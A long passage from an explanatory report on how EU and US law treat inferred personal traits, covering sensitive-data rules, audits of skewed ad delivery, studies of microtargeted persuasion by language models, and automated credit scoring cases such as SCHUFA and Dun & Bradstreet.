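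According to the draft, most sensitive traits create no significant risk if someone can infer them only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", or if the information doesn't concern a specific person "with certainty", so the GDPR's general rules would be enough in those cases. The draft used almost the same words as the Court's ruling in *OT* to reverse it. That ruling had extended Article 9 to data that reveal a trait "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

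The draft's distinction resembles Tufekci's but is not the same. The draft would have excluded deduction, which is close to what she calls modelling, but also cross-referencing and collation, which are aggregation. Its certainty condition would have excluded most inferred attributes even if a company had written them down, since an entry such as "high affinity" or "61 per cent" is never certain.

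The till receipt example illustrates the strongest reason for the change. If everything that could reveal a trait is special category data, Article 9 covers far more than anyone can manage, and companies can't tell which of their records fall under it. Noyb concedes that companies often find it hard to separate sensitive data from the rest. The draft also justified the change by proportionality, the principle that a restriction should be no greater than the risk requires. Solove's criticism of special categories supports the complaint that they cover too much, but not the draft's assumption that deduced traits carry little risk.

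That assumption is hard to defend. Noyb argues that people who hide a trait, so that others can only infer it, often need protection most. It describes a woman who lost a child during pregnancy. She had never announced the pregnancy online, but advertising systems inferred it and kept showing her products for a child of the age hers would have been. Noyb also describes an employer who uses records of toilet breaks to infer that an employee is ill. It says it has hardly ever seen a case in which data directly revealed a sensitive trait, so Article 9 would rarely have applied under the draft.

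Noyb also objects that people who shared a diagnosis would have kept the protection of Article 9, while those who withheld one would have lost it. This is true of people who tell only a doctor or an employer, but less true of those who tell the world, because Article 9 already has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public. Finally, Noyb objects that the Commission would have breached Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty that all EU members have signed and that protects data "revealing" such traits.

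The Commission removed the change before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

Other parts of the proposal could still affect inferences. The Commission wanted to specify that information isn't personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A data broker that attaches "interested in fitness" to a cookie might then have claimed that the GDPR didn't apply to it. The member states opposed the change in the Council of the EU. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their joint position of 21 October 2026, announced in *Digital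 rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), keeps the existing definition of personal data.

The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data left in AI training sets. As worded in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), it would require developers to try to avoid such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the system from using the data to produce outputs. The exception wouldn't cover developers who needed the sensitive data for their purpose, such as those training a model on people's known sexual orientation to predict it in others. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) supports an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally, but complains that the Council is leaving too much to regulators, whose "maximalist readings" he blames for making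 reform necessary.

The Council's position also allows sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. Sources disagree about how far it loosens the rules on ordinary personal data. Noyb's *AI*, a statement from October 2026, claims that companies could lawfully use almost any personal data "in the context of AI". *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes a milder change, in which a company must still have a legitimate interest and people can still object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

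The Council can't begin negotiating until the European Parliament has its own position. The Parliament had none in late October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. According to noyb's *Ranking*, some would strengthen protections and others would weaken them. A draft report would strengthen them, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Neither Rudl nor White mentions any attempt to bring back "directly reveals". As of December 2026, Article 9 still has the wording that the Court interpreted in *OT*, so an inferred trait can still be special category data.

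### Inferences in American state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules on inferences come mainly from the states. The definition of personal information in California's Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and similar traits.

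California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told a state legislator in a 2022 opinion that people's right to see their personal information extends to inferences a business has generated itself. The business must disclose any inference that it drew from the kinds of information listed in the law and used to create a profile. If it works out a customer's full postcode only to deliver a parcel, it doesn't have to disclose the postcode, because it isn't building a profile of her. A business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm, but if it withholds an inference on that ground, it has to explain why.

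Bonta's opinion also treats inference more strictly than aggregation in one respect. California's law exempts publicly available information, such as tax rolls, so a business that only compiles these records need not disclose them. If the business infers something from the same records to build a profile, it must disclose the inference. This is close to a legal version of Tufekci's distinction, although it only gives people a right to see the inference and doesn't stop anyone from making it.

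Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that a company derives from data unrelated to health. This includes "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data", even when the inference is made by an algorithm. The state attorney general's guidance gives a retailer's pregnancy prediction score, evidently Target's, as an example of protected data. A company generally needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond the service a customer has asked for, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Customers can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

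Other states have tried to avoid the problem of the till receipt. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, treats data as health data if a company uses them to identify someone's health status. A receipt for unscented soap is ordinary data until the shop uses it to look for pregnant customers, after which the shop can't sell it. This rule is easier to apply than the EU's, but it protects people less against a company that collects revealing data now and decides later how to use them.

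Colorado's rules, adopted in 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions about traits such as religion, health or sexual orientation. Their example is a company that uses location data to infer someone's religion from visits to a mosque. The company generally needs consent unless the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable adult, it deletes the inference within 24 hours of using it, and it neither shares the inference nor uses it for anything else. In July 2026, Connecticut followed California in giving people a right to see inferences about themselves.

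### Rules about origin and rules about content

Some data protection rules depend on how an organisation obtained the data, and others on what the data reveal or how the organisation uses them. Rules of the first kind tend not to cover inferred attributes, because nobody provided them. For example, the GDPR's right to take one's data to another company covers data that the person provided. Regulators count observed data, such as location histories, as provided, but not anything the company inferred from them. California's ordinary right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which excludes inferences. A separate Californian law requires data brokers to delete inferences as well.

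| Rule | What it depends on | Does it cover an inferred attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: right to transfer data | Whether the person provided the data | No |
| GDPR: special category data | What the data reveal | Yes |
| Leaked Omnibus draft | Whether the data reveal a trait directly | Mostly not |
| California: right to see data | Whether an inference helps to build a profile | Yes |
| California: ordinary right to deletion | Whether the business collected the data from the person | Probably not |
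| Washington: health data | What the data reveal | Yes |
| Maryland: health data | What the company uses the data for | Yes, if it indicates health |

California also gives people a right to limit how businesses use sensitive information, such as their precise location. The right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them. A company's purpose therefore matters in California, whereas under *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* it doesn't affect whether Article 9 covers the data.

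Rules based on what data reveals protect inferred attributes well, but only those they list. In Europe, a home address is not special category data, even when revealing it would endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner. In California, her entry in the property register is public information, so a business could include it in a file without having to show her the file. But if the business also inferred from the register that she was wealthy and added this to a profile, she would have a right to see the inference.

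## Inferred traits in ad targeting and the rules on it

Laws that list sensitive traits are hardest to apply to advertising, because an ad system can sort people by a trait without recording it. The sorting happens both when the advertiser chooses an audience and when the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad.

### From the advertiser to the screen

A forestry company that wants to recruit workers through Facebook can target a segment, such as adults interested in the outdoors. This is Tufekci's aggregate profiling, although Facebook may have had to infer the interest. The company can also upload a list of its present employees and ask for a "lookalike" audience. Facebook matches the names, email addresses and phone numbers to its users' accounts, which is record linkage, and then looks for other users who resemble those employees. This second step is modelling, with the employees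 as the training population, and nobody at either company has to know what the employees have in common.

The forestry company has now decided who may see its advertisement, but not who will. Whenever Facebook has space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank the competing advertisements:

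total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose the forestry company bids £2 per click, and Facebook's software predicts that 1.2 per cent of men and 0.9 per cent of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 2.4p when shown to a man and 1.8p when shown to a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 2p for every user, the forestry company wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, although men are predicted to be only a third more likely to click.

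In practice, predictions and rival bids vary from person to person, so the split between men and women is rarely complete. But the software can produce it without data on anyone's gender, by using data that differ between men and women on average, such as the pages they follow.

### Skewed delivery

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure how much the platform's ad delivery sorts people by gender and race. They ran ads for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that only the content differed. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90 per cent men and 72 per cent white for lumber industry jobs, 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs.

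Facebook doesn't report the race of an audience, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build a target list with white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. If Facebook reported a viewer in Charlotte, for example, they could tell whether the viewer came from the white or the Black part of the list. About a tenth of the views fell outside these markets.

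The skew could have arisen because men clicked more on some advertisements and Facebook's software learned from their clicks. To test this, Ali and colleagues took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the advertisements targeted all American adults on Facebook, men still made up about 60 per cent of the audience for the "male" squares and about 45 per cent for the "female" ones. No viewer could have reacted to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified them and predicted whom they would interest.

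Part of the sorting comes from ad budgets and competition between advertisers, not from predictions about individuals. When the researchers ran one advertisement with different budgets, the share of men in its audience fell from over 55 per cent at the lowest budgets to under 45 per cent at the highest. Women seem to cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them, so a cheap campaign loses more of the auctions for women.

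Other researchers have found skewed delivery on different platforms and in different kinds of campaign. Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that wanted its Google search advertisements for small-business support to reach men and women equally, but Google showed them disproportionately to users it had labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke also cite a study in which a Californian food benefit campaign consistently reached too few Spanish speakers.

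An obvious remedy is to hide sensitive traits from the software. Facebook agreed to do this in its lookalike tool for housing, job and credit advertisements when it settled a lawsuit by fair housing groups in 2019. The new version ignored the age, gender, relationship status, religion, politics, school and postcode in users' profiles. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions by uploading lists of 10,000 New York voters.

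| List uploaded | Audience with the ordinary tool | Audience with the traits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| Only men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

Removing the gender field made little difference to the tool, because Facebook's other data on its users carried nearly the same information. Sapiezynski and colleagues found a similar pattern for age, and their less direct tests suggested one for race and politics. They don't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, since it did what it had promised, but the change achieved very little. Meta later gave up the modified tool under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice.

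### Cambridge Analytica

These audits show that platforms can predict who will respond to a message. Tufekci feared that a campaign could go further by modelling a voter's weaknesses and then writing the message that best exploits them. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed to do almost exactly that.

The company obtained its data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose app gave Facebook users a personality test. A few hundred thousand people took it, and the app also collected data about their friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people. Data from those who took the test was used to train a model to infer other people's personalities.

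Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, told Parliament in October 2020 that her investigation had ended. She found that the company's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The company had claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which she thought might be an exaggeration. Her investigators also found that some staff had worried that the leadership's public claims didn't match reality.

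Denham found no involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about the UK Independence Party's data. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) nevertheless lists the Vote Leave campaign among the company's clients. Denham's account is more reliable on this point because her office had seized the company's computers.

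Denham's office had already fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018 for failing to protect users' data. The case established that data had been seriously misused, but she had no means of measuring whether the personality models changed anyone's vote.

### Personality and purchases

The best-known evidence that such targeting works comes from shopping. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, advertised a beauty retailer to more than three million women on Facebook. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality, so the researchers used a database of personality tests to find Likes typical of extraverts or introverts, such as "Stargate" for introverts. They then showed each group some advertisements written for extraverts and some for introverts.

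| | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement matched personality | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Advertisement didn't match | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

Women were about 1.5 times as likely to make a purchase when the advertisement matched, or roughly five extra purchases for every 100,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks. In another experiment, matching an advertisement for a crossword app to people's openness to experience helped among those low in openness but had no clear effect among those high in it.

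In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that the study's researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook had chosen who within each audience saw which advertisement. If Facebook's software showed the matching advertisements to women who were more likely to buy, purchases would have risen even if personality had no effect. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) likewise warns that platforms' tests of competing advertisements don't support conclusions about cause and effect in the way a randomised experiment would.

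The comparison may also overstate the benefit of targeting, since a mismatched advertisement can put people off. The third experiment by Matz and colleagues was closer to the choice an advertiser faces, because it compared a games company's usual text with one written for introverts. The share of people who installed the game rose from 0.32 per cent with the usual text to 0.37 per cent with the introvert text. However, the researchers inferred personality from a single Like, and a model with access to someone's full history might do better.

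### Experiments on political messages

Political persuasion is harder to study than shopping because there is no purchase to count. Most researchers ask people their opinions after they see a message. A fair test of targeting compares tailored messages with the best single message a campaign could send to everybody.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested microtargeting in an experiment described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or a basic income to more than 23,000 Americans, and used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 other people. Choosing an advertisement by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the single best one. Using up to four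 characteristics added nothing, and the benefit was smaller in the second campaign. These results support the old practice of sorting voters into broad groups at least as much as the detailed modelling that Tufekci thought would replace it.

Language models can write a separate message for each person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested such messages. Participants gave details such as their age, education and party, and GPT-4 immediately wrote some of them a tailored message of about 200 words. Others received a message tailored to someone with different traits, or the model's best general argument. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

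| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to the wrong traits | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the difference in persuasiveness between correctly tailored messages and general ones could easily be due to chance. But messages tailored to the wrong traits were only half as persuasive as general ones, a statistically significant difference. Campaigns that rely on inferred traits therefore risk losing persuasiveness when the inferences are wrong. *Accuracy of Microtargeted Policy Positions* found that the models campaigns used in 2012 were right about voters' views between 36 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on the issue and the state.

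In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result doesn't prove tailoring is useless, since a better model or method might succeed. Simchon and colleagues had already reported more positive results for personality. They asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found real political advertisements, and the ratings were higher when an advertisement suited a person's openness to experience. They estimate that a typical improvement in the match would push about 2,500 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the rating scale. However, people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. The effect was also less than half as large when ChatGPT wrote the matching versions.

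A conversation might give a model more opportunity to use personal details. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had their personal details, the odds that they moved towards its position were about 82 per cent higher than with a human opponent. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both comparisons are with human opponents, so they don't directly show how much the details helped GPT-4.

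The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), makes the comparison directly. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The study tested three ways of using personal data, including giving the model a participant's own explanation of their views. On average, the data added 0.43 percentage points of persuasion (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, in conversations that already moved people by about eight points. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

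Smaller studies have had broadly similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages from a model moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but there was no evidence that customised messages did better than a generic one. A recent field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that even the persuasion itself may be weak outside the laboratory.

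Nearly all these political experiments gave the model traits that participants had disclosed. A real campaign would often have to infer them, which would reduce the benefit. If the gain from matching rises steadily with a trait, a campaign using predictions that correlate at 0.4 with the actual trait, about as good as those from Facebook Likes, would keep only about 40 per cent of the gain. An advantage of 0.43 points would shrink to less than 0.2 points.

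That is evidence against the idea that knowing more about voters makes messages irresistible, but the experiments hardly test whether messages can exploit the weaknesses Tufekci had in mind. Researchers can ethically tailor an argument about NATO to someone's age, but it is harder to justify finding people who are close to despair and testing which message makes them feel worse. Simchon and colleagues mention a 2017 report that Facebook could identify teenagers who felt "worthless", although the company said it had never offered this to advertisers.

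Averages may also hide effects on small groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on digital campaigns for focusing on the average user, although these campaigns target particular people. A message that keeps a few thousand voters at home could matter in a close election but barely show up in a national sample.

### The EU's rules on targeted advertising

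The EU restricts some of this targeting whether or not it persuades anyone. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bars platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling, in the legal sense, "using special categories of personal data". Unlike the GDPR, this rule makes no exception for explicit consent. If a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, Article 28(2) bars it from using any of that user's personal data for profiling-based advertising. The DSA doesn't require platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor.

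Both rules cover aggregation as well as modelling. Whether Article 26(3) applies depends on what the data reveal. After the EU Court's ruling in *OT*, a platform can't avoid the article by saying that it only inferred a user's religion.

The rule's clearest early effect was on LinkedIn. In February 2024 campaign groups complained that advertisers could target LinkedIn users by the groups they had joined, which might indicate their politics or religion. The European Commission asked the company for information in March, and LinkedIn withdrew the option in Europe in June. Campaigners made a similar complaint about X in July 2025. By the end of that year the Commission had imposed one fine under the DSA, of €120 million on X. The reasons for the fine included an inadequate public archive of advertisements but not targeting.

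Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to Tufekci's distinction. Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements has to meet three conditions:

- they collected the data from the person concerned
- the person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
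- the targeting doesn't involve profiling with special category data.

The same conditions apply to "ad delivery techniques", which the Regulation defines to include automated optimisation of who sees an advertisement. The conditions therefore cover the auction as well as the advertiser's choice of audience. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers if they don't use personal data to select among them.

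The first condition mainly blocks aggregation. A campaign can't buy a magazine's subscriber list or a broker's file, because it didn't collect those data from the voters. Data it observes itself, such as clicks on its own website, probably qualify, since EU regulators read the same phrase in the GDPR to include observation.

Inferred attributes fit the condition badly, because nobody collects a prediction from the person it describes. A platform could reply that it collected the person's clicks and only calculated the rest. The third condition is harder to avoid, because political opinions are special category data. It may even apply to Tufekci's "environmental voter" when the label comes from a survey answer, if the answer reveals the voter's politics.

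The largest platforms left the market instead of testing these conditions. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Meta announced the same in July 2025, citing "unworkable requirements", and included ads on social issues, so charities could no longer run those ads either. Both companies withdrew in autumn 2025. Campaigns can still publish ordinary posts, and the platforms' software also predicts who will respond to those.

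The EU and the United States have also tried telling people why they see an advertisement. *Shielding citizens?* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2024) tested such notices on 1,331 people. Notices modelled on the DSA and on an American bill made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. But awareness may not be enough. In the three studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), political advertisements matched to people's personality kept their advantage even when people saw pop-up warnings about them. The shoppers in Kim and colleagues' experiments seemed to react more strongly to being told why they saw an advertisement.

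### Advertising based on chatbot conversations

People tell chatbots much of what an advertiser would otherwise have to infer. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose content and advertisements. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. The list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, although the change did not initially apply in the EU or the UK.

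OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. When the test began in February, it said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allowed personalisation, to past chats. It promised not to give conversations to advertisers or place ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. It also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, which means the protection for minors depends partly on an inference. The same month, Anthropic promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

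These exclusions cover a conversation's topics, not what someone could infer from them. A woman who asks for unscented soap, alcohol-free wine and a ginger biscuit recipe hasn't mentioned her health. If the company's software predicts that she would click on an advertisement for prams, the company may have followed its own rule and still acted on her pregnancy. To prevent this, the company would have to check whether ordinary topics together predict a sensitive trait, which it didn't promise to do in its announcement.

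The DSA might not help her either. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads information from its users to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that definition.

### Traits the system never names

The same difficulty applies to ad delivery on social networks. Article 26(3) doesn't cover the ads for lumber jobs that reached mostly men, because gender is not special category data. The ads for taxi jobs that reached mostly Black users are a better test, because ethnic origin is in that category. Facebook could say that it used only clicks and similar records and never noted anyone's ethnicity. The EU Court's rulings on data that indirectly reveal a trait weaken that defence.

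However, an audit shows the make-up of an audience, not how much the data reveal about each person in it. About half of the people Ali and colleagues targeted were Black, compared with 75 per cent of those who saw the taxi jobs. Learning that someone saw the advertisement therefore triples the odds that the person is Black, the same increase as for unscented soap and pregnancy. If a shift of that size breaks the rule, most optimised advertising breaks it. If it doesn't, a platform can combine many small signals to produce a strongly sorted audience and stay within the law.

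American authorities have tried regulating who sees an advertisement. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta has to compare the people who see a housing advertisement with those who were eligible to see it. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60 per cent of the views go to women, the "variance" is 10 per cent. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep the variance to 10 per cent or less for gender in 91.7 per cent of cases and for race in 81 per cent. Its software adjusts bids to reduce the variance. Meta has extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

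This approach detects a skew that no database field records. But to correct the skew, Meta has to know the racial make-up of an audience, so it infers race from surnames and postcodes, using the same method that Kenny and colleagues applied to voters. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the result is the same as if the software had received them. A complete ban on inferring ethnicity would stop Meta from measuring the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

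Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without the correction. The correction reduced the variance, but each advertisement reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement's target is also based on views, not people, so Meta could meet it by showing an advertisement for a flat to the same few women repeatedly, or by showing it to fewer men. In the researchers' tests, splitting an advertiser's budget between demographic groups cost less than Meta's method and reached more people in every group.

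Measuring results works for jobs and housing because the harm comes from excluding people. It doesn't help a woman who has told nobody she is pregnant and keeps seeing advertisements for prams, since nobody wants those advertisements to reach a cross-section of the public. A ban on using pregnancy data may not help her either, if the platform has predicted only that she will click. The DSA's rule for minors would protect her if it applied to adults, because it prohibits advertising based on profiling, whatever the data reveal. Platforms could still choose advertisements based on the page she was reading, but they would lose useful predictions as well as intrusive ones.

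## Inferred traits in automated decisions about people

A person can ignore an advertisement based on a wrong inference, but if a lender, an employer or a police force acts on a wrong inference, she may lose a loan, a job or her freedom. Her options then depend partly on whether the organisation relied on a record or a prediction.

### Two refusals

Suppose a bank refuses loans to two women. Anna's file shows a missed credit card payment. If she did pay, a bank statement will prove it and the card company can correct the record. Beth has never missed a payment, but the bank's model gives her a 12 per cent chance of default, and the bank's limit is 10 per cent. No document can refute that figure. If it is accurate, 120 of every 1,000 applicants like Beth would default and 880 would repay, and she can't show in advance that she is one of the 880. Her clean record doesn't help, because the estimate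 already takes it into account.

Beth can't prove the bank wrong afterwards either, because it never lends her the money. If the default rate among such applicants fell to 6 per cent, a bank that refused them all would see no repayments from them and might never notice the change. By contrast, a wrong pregnancy estimate becomes apparent within nine months.

However, Anna's refusal also involves a prediction, so the two cases differ less than they seem to. The bank refuses her because people who have missed one payment are more likely to miss another. If the record is right, Anna, like Beth, cannot prove that she will pay next time. Anna's advantage is that she can check the fact behind the prediction and easily see why it matters to a lender.

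Beth might not recognise the facts that counted against her. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay later. They predicted who would default from traces such as the type of device, the email provider, the time of day and whether customers typed their names without capital letters. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, they could use these traces to identify the defaulter 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.3 per cent using a credit agency's score and 73.6 per cent using both. Such a model could help someone with no credit history to get a loan. But if it rejects a customer partly for typing in lower case, the customer has no false record to correct.

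### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter if the decision uses special category data.

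The article applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve profiling in the legal sense. A bank that automatically refused everyone with a recorded missed payment would need an exception, as would one that predicted defaults. A bank also can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. According to the EU regulators' guidelines, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

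Lenders often buy their scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the scores of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

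The Court rejected that defence. It reasoned that a "decision" can include the calculation of a probability, that SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the score plays a determining role in what the lender does. Otherwise, neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

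Under the ruling, whether an inference counts as a decision depends on how someone else uses it. SCHUFA's calculation is a decision if a bank follows the score automatically, but may not be if the bank treats it as one of many considerations. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court left it to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether an exception applied.

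The German court doubted that national law provided one. Under the law in question, Anna can keep a debt out of her score by disputing it in time, but Beth has no similar way to dispute an unfavourable statistical pattern. A credit agency can count an unpaid debt only under certain conditions, such as when a court has confirmed it or the debtor has acknowledged it. Otherwise, the debt can count if the creditor has sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the debtor that it may affect her score, and she hasn't disputed it. For the other data in the score, the law mainly requires a recognised statistical method showing that they are relevant, and forbids a score based on addresses alone.

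### What explanation a person is owed

If the calculation is a decision, the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal.

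An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert thought the agency should also supply scores it had calculated for other people in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate, since nobody can test a formula using only their own data.

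The Court was less demanding about detail. It held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. A complex formula wouldn't provide that, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if the pass mark was 60 and CK scored 52, the agency might tell her that she would have scored 63 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

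Such an explanation lets CK notice if the agency has the wrong moving date, and she can check her data through the ordinary right of access. She can't learn from it whether people who move often are worse at paying phone bills. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed would also require the agency to justify that link.

The Court was stricter about claims of secrecy. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. CK might never see the other people's scores, but a regulator or court could examine them for her.

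### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may decide automatically. It would also have specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a phone company that receives 40 applications a day would struggle to show that it needs a computer to refuse them, because an employee could easily read them all. Under the Commission's proposal, that would no longer count against the company.

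EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that it made automated decisions easier. The change of form matters less than these objections suggest, because both versions allow automated decisions only in the same three cases. The clarification about contracts would matter more, because it widens the exception companies are most likely to use.

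The member states soon retreated from the change. Their first compromise appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) considered in May restated the right in an explanatory recital, but seemed to keep the point about decisions that a human could make. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) summarised the planned changes to the GDPR and listed none to Article 22. White's account of the position agreed in October doesn't mention any either. The European Parliament could still revive the change in its own position, but as of December 2026 Article 22 applies as it did when the Court decided the SCHUFA case.

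### Inferences that the AI Act bans

Article 22 regulates decisions but leaves companies free to make many of the inferences behind them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI to infer things about people, whether or not a decision follows. Three of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Banned inference | Exception | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's risk of committing a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Helping a human assess involvement in a crime, based on verifiable facts directly linked to it | Usually, predicting where crimes will happen |
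| Emotions at work or in education, from biometric data | Medical or safety reasons | Customers' emotions |
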